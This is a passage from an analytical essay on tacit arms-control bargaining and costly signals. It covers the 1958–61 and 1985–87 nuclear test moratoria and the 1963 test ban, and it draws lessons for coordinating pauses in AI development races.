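Political scientists later studied how these silent bargains fail. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 2011, first published in 1985) examines rivals that misrepresent their intentions, have poor intelligence, misread each other's actions or cannot fully control their own forces. Downs and Rocke then simulated arms races for *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011, first published in 1987). One simulated state practised "cautious reciprocity", answering a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. If both sides do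 this, the exchange can fade away. When each answers a cut with one half as large, a first cut of 100 missiles brings one of 50, then 25. Downs and Rocke also found that tacit bargaining becomes almost impossible if the sides' perceptions are biased enough. Osgood's rule of repeating a step of about the same size is a sensible response to the first problem but does little about the second.

### Why a step has to cost something

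A state can also use its first step to show what kind of rival it is. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains and tests his model. In it, trustworthy states prefer joint restraint to exploiting the other side, while untrustworthy states prefer to exploit it. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. They play two rounds, and the stakes can be higher or lower in the first than in the second.

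An untrustworthy state will cooperate in a trivial first round to win its rival's confidence, then exploit that confidence when more is at stake. It gives up little by cooperating early, so its cooperation reveals almost nothing about its intentions. But if the first round is too important, even a trustworthy state won't cooperate, because misjudging its rival would do it too much harm. A useful first step requires a sacrifice large enough to deter a state that plans to cheat, but not so large that it would ruin an honest one.

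Suppose two players face the payoffs in Yoder and Haynes's experiment, and each thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. An untrustworthy player does better by faking cooperation if the first round is worth less than two-thirds as much as the second. A trustworthy player stops risking cooperation once the first round is worth twice as much as the second. Between those limits, only trustworthy players cooperate.

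In Kydd's model, a suitable first step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other, but the range of suitable sizes narrows as trust falls. With the same payoffs and a one-in-ten chance that the other player is trustworthy, the first round must be worth between 20% and 25% of the second. A real government could not measure the stakes that finely.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly undergraduates, play the game for money. Trustworthy pairs cooperated most when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of cooperative first moves came from trustworthy players, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. But when initial trust was low, trustworthy pairs still failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes, far more often than the model predicts.

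The physicist Richard Garwin's 1985 proposal fits the theory well. As quoted in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, he wanted the United States to send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, pile 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos, mothball half its strategic bombers, and then give the Soviet Union six weeks to follow. Putting half the force out of action would be a sacrifice, but the other half could still retaliate, and the army could dig the silos out again.

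*Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (Freeman, 2025) recommends starting with actions that require little sacrifice, many of which involve not much more than a statement by a leader. Freeman hopes these will make later steps politically easier, and they may. But a hostile government could make the same statements, so they are poor evidence of good intentions. Likewise, an AI company's promise not to build a system that is still out of reach shows very little about its priorities, while delaying a finished model shows more because the company gives up revenue.

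### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Kydd's trustworthy states are in a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if sure the other will too, but a hunter who expects to be abandoned should go after a hare.

The earlier example becomes a stag hunt if T falls from 5 to 2, below the 3 that each side gets from joint restraint. A side that is sure its rival will hold back has no reason to cheat. A side that expects its rival to race should still race, since racing is then worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. With these payoffs, a side should hold back if it is at least 50% confident that its rival will too. If being left behind is worth −4 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to 83%. Two sides that both prefer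 joint restraint can therefore still end up racing if neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, because the race is so dangerous that winning it is worse than stopping together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the dangers as losing the race, provoking a war that might turn nuclear, and a victory by the AI itself over all of humanity. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) also arrive at a stag hunt, but their reason is that many people can use the same AI model at once. Their argument works for commercial benefits but not for military advantage, which one side can have only at the other's expense.

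Other analyses start from the prisoner's dilemma, including *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), also of RAND, finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of the risk and the value of winning.

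In Roussel and colleagues' model, whether a state does better by matching a rival's pause depends on how bad losing control of AI would be compared with how good winning safely would be. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states that are fairly sure what winning requires and are in a winner-takes-all contest. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If winning brings only 70% of the winner-takes-all advantage, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues also find cases where the two sides' incentives differ, so that a worried leader pauses while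 a less worried laggard races to overtake it.

A race is weak evidence of which game the rivals are playing. As Downs and Rocke point out, an arms race requires only that each side would rather race alongside its rival than hold back alone. That is true in both games, and also of a state that prefers racing even to joint restraint. Signals and inspections will not persuade such a state to stop.

Better evidence would come from a side that could overtake a restrained rival and chose not to. In a prisoner's dilemma, that side would hold back only under threat of retaliation, whereas in a stag hunt, confidence in the rival's restraint would be enough. Such cases will be rare, because rivals are seldom that sure of each other. It would also help to know how long a lead in AI lasts, whether it brings lasting power, and how likely leaders privately consider a loss of control. Willingness to accept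 inspection is a weaker clue, since a state may refuse because it plans to cheat or because it wants to protect unrelated secrets.

Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. These are evidence of concern, but not that any government would give up a chance to win. Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead suggests that at least one senior official sees a prisoner's dilemma. A government that cannot tell whether it faces one should plan as if it does, with detection fast enough that cheating would not be worthwhile, because reassurance alone would fail in a prisoner's dilemma.

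## Did the 1958–61 nuclear test moratorium lead to the 1963 test ban?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, before they knew how reliably they could detect violations. Each country had declared its own moratorium, without a treaty, and was free to end it. They spent most of the next three years arguing about inspections, and the moratorium had lasted almost that long when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The treaty that all three signed in August 1963 covered less than the moratorium had, because it banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground.

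The moratorium led to the treaty only indirectly. It forced scientists to work out which tests a rival could detect, and by April 1959 their work had produced an American proposal for a partial ban, much like the one Moscow accepted four years later.

### Three separate promises

The Soviet Union moved first, declaring an end to all its nuclear tests on 31 March 1958 and asking the United States and Britain to do the same. Nikita Khrushchev, who had just become head of the Soviet government, told China's premier in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958) that the Soviet Union would no longer consider itself bound if the other two kept testing.

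The Soviet promise to stop testing looks like a first step of the kind Osgood later recommended, but Moscow gave up very little by making it. Richards and Zavales (1996) note in their history of the detection dispute, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, that the Soviet Union had finished a very large test series nine days earlier. It needed time to study the results anyway, while the United States was about to start a series of its own. President Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) that the promise came "in bold headlines" and the escape clause "in small type". Eisenhower was thinking about propaganda too. According to the State Department historians' *Editorial Note* on the exchange, he liked one idea for a reply because it might "make Khrushchev squirm".

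Eisenhower was interested all the same. He went ahead with the American series that spring and summer, but had extra tests added in case he announced a pause afterwards. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) describes how Eisenhower's officials disagreed about who would gain from a pause. The deputy defense secretary expected it to put the United States at a military disadvantage. The president's science adviser, James Killian, thought it would help the United States because the country was ahead. If Killian was right, it is puzzling that Moscow proposed a pause.

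On 22 August 1958, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower offered to suspend US testing for one year from the start of negotiations, which he proposed for 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States would then renew the suspension a year at a time if an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress. His staff had also discussed a nine-month pause, but according to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, that would have made Washington seem to be stopping only until its next test series was ready.

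The ten weeks between the offer and the starting date gave all three nuclear powers a reason to test while they still could. The Defense Nuclear Agency counts 37 American events in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October, of which 19 were weapons tests and 18 were safety experiments. The Soviet Union conducted 17 tests in September and October, and Britain tested as well. If AI companies announced that they would stop training larger models in ten weeks, they would have the same incentive to train one more before the deadline.

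The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, after the talks opened. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, issued on 7 November, Eisenhower said that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue to suspend testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing. If Eisenhower had treated the two tests as cheating, the moratorium would have ended in its first week. McDonnell suggests that Eisenhower could be patient because he thought the autumn rush had involved "more testing than thinking".

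### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Eisenhower had based his offer on the findings of the Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries discussed how to police a test ban. They agreed fairly easily about explosions in the air and the oceans, which produce sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion traps its debris, so a distant observer has only the seismic waves to go on. The scientists had data from just one such test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.)

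Their method for identifying an explosion relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground first moves down. A station has to pick out this movement from the constant background shaking, which is hard when the event is small. If no station clearly records a downward movement, a small earthquake can look like a bomb. Small earthquakes are also much more common than large ones, so a system that has to identify smaller bombs must sort through many more events.

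Western scientists wanted at least five stations to get a clear signal from any event. They estimated that a worldwide system able to identify one-kiloton explosions would need about 650 stations, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, meant to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Both sides accepted it, but the Soviets estimated that the remaining 10% would still amount to 20 events a year, and the Americans estimated 100.

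Inspectors would have to visit those places. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, published inside the CIA, describes them looking for recently used mine shafts, excavations and instruments, and says they might have to drill many hundreds of feet to find radioactive material. The conference did not settle who could order a visit. The West wanted a visit for every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

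Scoville thought inspections could deter cheating without catching every violation. If inspectors could visit the unidentified events and a random selection of smaller ones, a country that cheated could never feel safe, which is the logic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Christian Herter, who became secretary of state in 1959, was willing to accept an imperfect system on these grounds. But *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one.

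Then the American tests of October 1958 cast doubt on the whole system. Two of them, of 5 and 19 kilotons, had produced useful seismic data. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva system would reach its 90% standard only at about 20 kilotons. Richards and Zavales give the formula that American seismologists were apparently using:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

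Here m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. Quadrupling the yield from 5 to 20 kilotons raises the magnitude only from about 4.4 to about 4.8. Earthquakes become much more common as magnitude falls. By American estimates from 1962, the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 170 above 4.0.

In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Better data later showed that the true number was close to zero. The negotiators could not have known that, but they treated estimates from a handful of explosions as settled facts.

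American scientists also worked out how a country might hide a test. If a bomb went off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of cracking, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. An expert panel thought a factor of ten more likely. The Soviet delegates were outraged, and asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. The question was politically fair, but a government that relies on a detection system needs to know how it could fail. Digging such a cavity was also difficult. By 1965 the United States had spent more than $3.2 million on preparations for a cavity for a 100-ton test and had not begun to build it.

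The dispute eventually narrowed to the number of inspections per year on Soviet territory.

| | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10, though Kennedy would consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Gave up on a comprehensive ban | None |

By early 1963 the two sides were only a few inspections apart, but Khrushchev believed that he had already met an American offer. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the State Department's account of these years, Soviet officials thought after two conversations, held without an interpreter, that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

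A few more inspections might not have been enough anyway, because inspectors would have seen more than test sites. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He also had some reason to fear spying, since Burr and Montford write that Eisenhower's government valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. A country that is behind has another reason to refuse inspectors, even if it doesn't plan to cheat.

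### From suspension to collapse

By February 1959, American officials no longer expected a treaty they could accept. McDonnell quotes the State Department's Douglas Dillon telling a White House meeting that propaganda now came first, and that the aim was to avoid blame if the talks failed. On 13 April Eisenhower suggested first banning only tests in the atmosphere, up to an altitude of 50 kilometres. He pointed out in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1959) that such a ban would not need automatic on-site inspections. Khrushchev turned it down because it would have let the United States go on testing underground and in space.

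The moratorium continued one extension at a time. In August 1959 the United States extended its suspension to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union promised not to test unless the Western powers did. But domestic pressure to resume testing was growing. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, called that autumn for a return to testing, perhaps underground.

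On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the American moratorium would expire two days later. He said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would not do so without giving notice. In practice it kept to the pause. The same statement promised further weapons research, including "laboratory-type experimentation". That phrase concealed plans for tiny nuclear explosions. According to McDonnell, Eisenhower had approved a set of them in October, to take place in January, each with a yield below that of a pound of TNT. A list of documents in the Office of the Historian's *August 1961* shows that Kennedy raised the limit for such experiments to one ton that month. McDonnell thinks that very small tests at least violated the moratorium's spirit. It is impossible to say whether they broke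 the moratorium itself, because no text defined a nuclear test.

France, an American ally, had not promised to refrain from testing. It exploded its first nuclear device in Algeria on 13 February 1960, while the Soviet Union was not testing. The device had a yield of 60 to 70 kilotons, and France went on to conduct more tests. The Soviet Union later accused the United States of prolonging the talks so that NATO could continue its research through the French.

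Even so, the three governments nearly reached an agreement that spring. The United States proposed a treaty covering all tests except underground ones below seismic magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted most of this, but wanted an uninspected moratorium on the smaller tests for four or five years. Eisenhower offered two years. The leaders were due to discuss the remaining differences at a summit in Paris in May, but they lost that chance when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory on 1 May.

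Kennedy took office in January 1961 promising another attempt at a test ban. When he met Khrushchev in Vienna in June, Khrushchev again threatened Western access to Berlin and would not accept more than three inspections. Afterward, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks in a way that made the Soviets seem to blame. In July his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, recommended preparing to test.

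The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing, announcing its decision on 30 August 1961 and exploding a bomb on 1 September. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an immediate ban on atmospheric tests. Kennedy ordered underground testing on 5 September, after two more Soviet explosions, but his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961) kept the offer open for four more days. The first American test followed on 15 September. The Soviet series ran to more than fifty explosions in about two months. One of them, on 30 October, had an estimated yield of 58 megatons and is still the largest nuclear explosion in history.

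McDonnell considers the difficulty of detecting cheating arguably the most important reason the moratorium failed. That difficulty certainly explains why there was no comprehensive treaty, and it also made Americans less willing to wait. In May 1961 a White House aide wrote that the military case for testing rested less on what the United States would learn than on the growing risk that the Soviets were testing in secret. But the moratorium ended when one side openly decided that it would rather test, not because anyone was caught cheating, so better seismographs would not have prevented it from ending.

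### Did Moscow prepare while it was talking?

On the day the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, the White House (1961) accused it of abandoning serious negotiations so that it would be free to test. Moscow had almost certainly been preparing for some time, since a test series on that scale takes more than a few days to organise. An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. It also found that they had made sizeable gains, including more explosive power for a given weight.

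Preparing to test did not in itself breach the moratorium. The United States had openly said that it would continue its weapons research, and on 8 August 1961 the White House asked for a standby plan to resume testing. Ten days later, Dean was considering how to announce an American test. He warned in *Memorandum from Dean to McCloy, August 18* (1961) that if the Soviets revealed an unannounced American test, the United States would lose "in the public opinion race".

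The Soviet resumption of testing in 1961 is harder to defend. The Soviet Union had promised in 1959 not to test unless the Western powers did, and neither the United States nor Britain had openly resumed. Moscow cited the French tests and the Berlin crisis as its reasons. Later in 1961, its negotiator gave another explanation, that the Americans were ahead in weapons development and the Soviet Union could not let them keep that advantage. If that was the real motive, the moratorium had a weakness from the start, because it froze a gap that the weaker side wanted to close.

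American intelligence had been looking mainly for explosions. In April 1961 it reported that the Soviets had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would do them too much political damage. The report eased concerns about cheating but gave no protection against a breakout. Another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian shows that Washington learned of the August announcement through intelligence channels before Moscow broadcast it. That gave the White House enough time to start drafting a statement, which it released about two hours after the broadcast.

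The American laboratories were not ready to resume testing. Richards and Zavales report that Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the country's nuclear weapons, had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case the purchase signalled a plan to test. The underground tests that began in September taught scientists little because the laboratories had prepared them at short notice with too few instruments. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union did.

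Some of that delay was political. Kennedy worried about bad publicity, and Macmillan hesitated to let him use Christmas Island, a British territory in the Pacific. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, did not think American security depended on atmospheric testing at that point. The pause did reduce American readiness, but the United States could tolerate this because it had begun with a lead and a large arsenal. A country that could be overtaken in eight months would have been in much more trouble. Preparations therefore matter more in AI, where a developer could assemble chips, data and staff for a large training run without breaking a promise not to start it.

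### Kennedy's speech and the summer of 1963

More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. That August, the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two draft treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections, while the other exempted underground tests and required no inspections. Khrushchev rejected both.

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He needed no vote or signature to make this pledge. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also demand a moratorium on underground tests.

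Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, had instructions to seek a comprehensive ban, but Khrushchev immediately ruled out any inspections. The negotiators turned to the previous August's draft treaty for a partial ban. The United States gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Soviet Union accepted one allowing withdrawal. They initialled the text on 25 July, and ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

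The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) that these months were a partial test of the theory that one side's conciliatory gestures can start a cycle of reciprocation. He traced a series of exchanges that began with the speech. Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming American broadcasts. Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed in June to set up an emergency "hot line", then concluded the test ban. In the autumn, Kennedy approved sales of American wheat to the Soviet Union. Etzioni dated the end of the experiment to Kennedy's assassination in November, though the exchanges had slowed by then.

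The sequence fits GRIT well. Kennedy announced his step publicly, carried it out without waiting for a promise, and received several kinds of response. But both sides gave up little in the early steps, as Etzioni recognised. The United States had finished its atmospheric series in the Pacific the previous November and had plenty of results to analyse, and missiles were making the Soviet bombers less important. By the logic of costly signals, neither gesture should have revealed much about the intentions of the side making it. Etzioni concluded instead that symbolic gestures can reduce tension enough for real negotiations to begin.

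The order of events also leaves room for doubt about the speech's effect. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev had exchanged secret messages before the speech. In the speech, Kennedy announced that the three had agreed to hold talks in Moscow, so Khrushchev had decided to negotiate before he heard it. The speech may still have improved the terms. Until late that spring, Khrushchev had refused to consider a treaty that exempted underground tests, but he accepted one three weeks after the speech.

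### Other reasons for the treaty

Many accounts of the test ban start with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev both mentioned the need for new arms control efforts in the messages that ended the crisis. The crisis probably made them want an agreement more, but they still did not know how to reach one. They argued about inspections through the following winter, and by spring they were stuck again.

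Fallout had worried the public since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of the crew died. The tests of 1961 and 1962 raised radioactivity around the world, and some scientists warned about iodine in milk. Kennedy seems to have cared about this more than his advisers did. According to the official record of a meeting in April 1962, everyone but the president seemed to think radiation in milk was "no real problem". Public anger helps explain why the treaty covered the tests that spread fallout. It explains the timing less well, since the protests were almost a decade old by 1963.

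The Soviet Union's quarrel with China better explains why Khrushchev changed his mind that summer. China was working on its own bomb and would not sign a ban. While Harriman was in Moscow, Chinese representatives led by Deng Xiaoping were also there, attacking Soviet policy. Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the only country refusing to cooperate on an emotional issue. Kennedy also hoped a treaty would put pressure on Beijing. But Khrushchev showed no interest when Harriman hinted at joint action against the Chinese programme, so his motive was more likely the contest for leadership of the communist world than fear of a Chinese bomb.

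None of these pressures would have produced a treaty that still required inspections, which negotiators had failed to agree on for almost five years. Leaving out underground tests removed that obstacle, because each side could detect most of the banned explosions from outside the other's territory. The treaty does not mention verification, and both governments assumed that national technical means would be enough. The same exemption had been on offer since 1959, so it explains why a treaty was possible but not why it came in 1963. The best explanations for the timing are the quarrel with China and the improvement in relations that Etzioni described, but the evidence does not clearly distinguish their effects.

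The exemption also made the treaty acceptable to the American military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on conditions that reflected the Soviet resumption of testing in 1961. They wanted a large underground test programme, well-maintained laboratories, better monitoring, and the ability to return quickly to atmospheric testing if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate gave its consent on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

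Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. In August 1963, the month of the signing, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series with higher yields.

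## What did the Soviet test moratorium of 1985 achieve when the United States refused to match it?

The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union were still conducting them when Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He tried to end the tests by stopping first. The Soviet Union set off no nuclear explosions between early August 1985 and late February 1987, while the United States continued testing.

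The moratorium's clearest achievement was to let American scientists place instruments around the main Soviet test site, which undercut the old argument that Moscow would never accept monitoring on its territory. It did not persuade President Ronald Reagan to stop testing. Both countries had stopped by the end of 1992, but mostly because of events after the moratorium ended.

### A moratorium with a moving deadline

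The idea for the moratorium came partly from Americans. In January 1985 the Center for Defense Information, a private group in Washington, proposed one in a letter to Gorbachev's predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reports that Moscow did not answer until late July, when the Soviet ambassador brought an unsigned telegram to the group's office.

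Gorbachev suggested a joint halt to nuclear testing in a private letter to Reagan on 10 June. He wrote again on 28 July to say that the Soviet Union would stop testing on its own, and announced this publicly the next day. He then repeatedly extended the moratorium.

| Announcement | How long the Soviet Union would refrain |
|---|---|
| July 1985 | From 6 August until 1 January 1986, or longer if the United States also stopped |
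| January 1986 | Until 31 March |
| March 1986 | After 31 March, until the next American test |
| May 1986 | Until 6 August |
| August 1986 | Until 1 January 1987 |
| December 1986 | Until the first American test of 1987 |

Under the March promise, the moratorium should have ended within weeks. The United States tested in April, and Moscow announced that it would resume testing. But it did not do so, and on 14 May, less than three weeks after the Chernobyl reactor accident, Gorbachev renewed the moratorium.

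Osgood's rules call for persistence when a rival does not respond, as the Soviet Union showed by extending its moratorium. It gave up little in the first five months, since its scientists could use them to study earlier results. It gave up more with each extension, because the United States was still learning from its own tests. The later months were therefore better evidence of Soviet intentions than the original announcement.

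Soviet officials thought the moratorium was putting their country at a growing disadvantage. In December 1986 five of them, including the defence minister, sent the Communist Party leadership a secret *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), which the Wilson Center has published in translation. They counted 23 American tests since the moratorium began and warned that holding back any longer might harm Soviet security. American analysts had already noticed signs of strain in August, when FBIS Trends (1986), a US government digest of foreign broadcasts, reported that Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify the latest extension to his own public.

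The five officials also cared a lot about publicity. They wanted to wait for the first American test of 1987 before resuming, and then to test at about the old rate, so that the Soviet Union would keep the goodwill it had earned. They timed the announcement for the end of the week, when Western media ran their fullest analysis. This supports the American suspicion that the moratorium was propaganda, although a government can benefit from good publicity and still be giving something up.

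The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviets followed on 26 February. By mid-September the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*.

### Why Reagan refused

One of Reagan's reasons for refusing to halt testing would have been enough on its own. In a December 1985 directive, which Bidgood and Revill quote, he concluded that "we will have to conduct nuclear tests" as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for their security. On that view, no monitoring system could have made a halt acceptable.

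American critics, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, replied that the laboratories could keep existing weapons reliable by inspecting them, testing their non-nuclear parts and rebuilding them to the original design. The United States has maintained its arsenal for 34 years without a nuclear explosion, which suggests the critics were right about existing weapons.

A joint halt to testing would have interfered more with American plans for new weapons than with Soviet ones. Since 1981 Reagan had been modernising the American arsenal with the B-1 bomber, the MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines, while the equivalent Soviet programme had begun in the late 1970s and had slowed by 1985. Gorbachev argued that nuclear weapons could not be upgraded without tests, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reports. The need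 for tests gave the Reagan administration a reason to refuse, since it was still upgrading its arsenal.

Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hinder the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned shield against missiles. They had some grounds for this, since a Soviet paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit explained how limits on testing could hold back American work on beam weapons and weapons in space.

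Reagan's best-known objection was that the Soviet Union had stopped testing only after getting what it needed. He told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* cites a similar NATO view that Moscow had completed the tests for two new missiles, the SS-24 and SS-25, before stopping.

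American officials believed that the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusually large number of tests before the moratorium. Outsiders could partly check this using the monthly tables for the two main test sites in *Known Soviet Nuclear Explosions, 1949-1985* (Sands, Norris and Cochran, 1986). By Russia's later official count, the Soviet Union conducted 27 tests in 1984 and ten in the seven months before the halt, a slower rate of about 17 a year. It could still have rushed tests in the final weeks, and it may well have already completed the missile tests. A company that paused AI training just after finishing a new model would invite the same suspicion, whatever its motives.

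The administration's opponents found its objection about verification the easiest to attack. Jack Matlock, a White House adviser who later became ambassador to Moscow, recalled that the sudden end of the 1958–61 moratorium had left officials determined "never to be taken in again". But the Soviet Union had ended that moratorium openly, so better monitoring would not have saved it.

The way Gorbachev made the offer did not help. He announced it publicly at the same time as he conveyed it officially, which Matlock thought was what Moscow did when it expected no agreement. The White House was no more diplomatic. After receiving Gorbachev's letter, it hurried out a public invitation for Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada, to have a counter-offer ready before he spoke. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction. The exchange supports Bidgood and Revill's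 recommendation to discuss such steps privately first.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. The Soviet site was near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

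Researchers from the University of California, San Diego, the University of Nevada and the University of Colorado set up the project's first seismic station in the Soviet Union on 9 July. The Soviet leadership approved the project the same day in *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), so the Americans must have been in Kazakhstan with their equipment before the decision was final. Soviet and American scientists ran the stations together.

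The stations were about 200 kilometres from the test site, close enough to pick up rapid vibrations that help to reveal small explosions but fade before they reach another continent. Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987), in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, describe the equipment. The team began with portable seismometers on the surface while Soviet workers drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, where there would be less background noise. The permanent instruments would record ground movement 250 times a second. NRDC expected them to detect explosions of only a few tons at the test site, roughly a thousandth of the five kilotons that negotiators had argued about in 1958.

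The stations could also help with an old dispute about the size of Soviet tests. The United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which both countries had signed in 1974 but not ratified. American seismologists estimated the yields from distant signals, but the rock under Kazakhstan seemed to carry seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looked bigger than an identical one in Nevada. By the formula that American seismologists used in 1959, a signal 0.2 magnitude units too strong doubles the estimated yield, so a legal 100-kiloton test would look like a 200-kiloton one. Measurements near the test site could show how much to correct the estimates.

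Once the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during its tests. The scientists therefore had to calibrate the stations by other means, and that September they set off three large chemical explosions in the region. The restriction mattered more for measuring yields than for checking a ban, since under a ban there would be no tests to hide. It also suggests why Moscow had found the stations easy to accept in 1986, when it was not testing and they could reveal little about its weapons programme.

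Three stations near one site could not monitor the whole country. On 1 August 1986, during the moratorium, a suspicious seismic disturbance occurred near the other Soviet test site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Such events were rare there, and regional data were not enough to identify it. According to Smith, a British earth scientist, researchers used more distant recordings to show that it had been an earthquake. They published their findings in 1989, more than two years after the moratorium ended.

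The Reagan administration made the American half of the project difficult. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada and California only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the device Washington wanted to use to measure large explosions. The Soviet side thought seismologists were the wrong delegation for that, and NRDC chose the sites without them. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, publicly criticised the project, but others in the government quietly helped NRDC.

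The project had more effect on Congress. NRDC reports that some influential moderates saw it as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification might be changing. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest tests during 1987, the first time it had passed a binding moratorium. Congressional negotiators dropped the measure in October, days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik.

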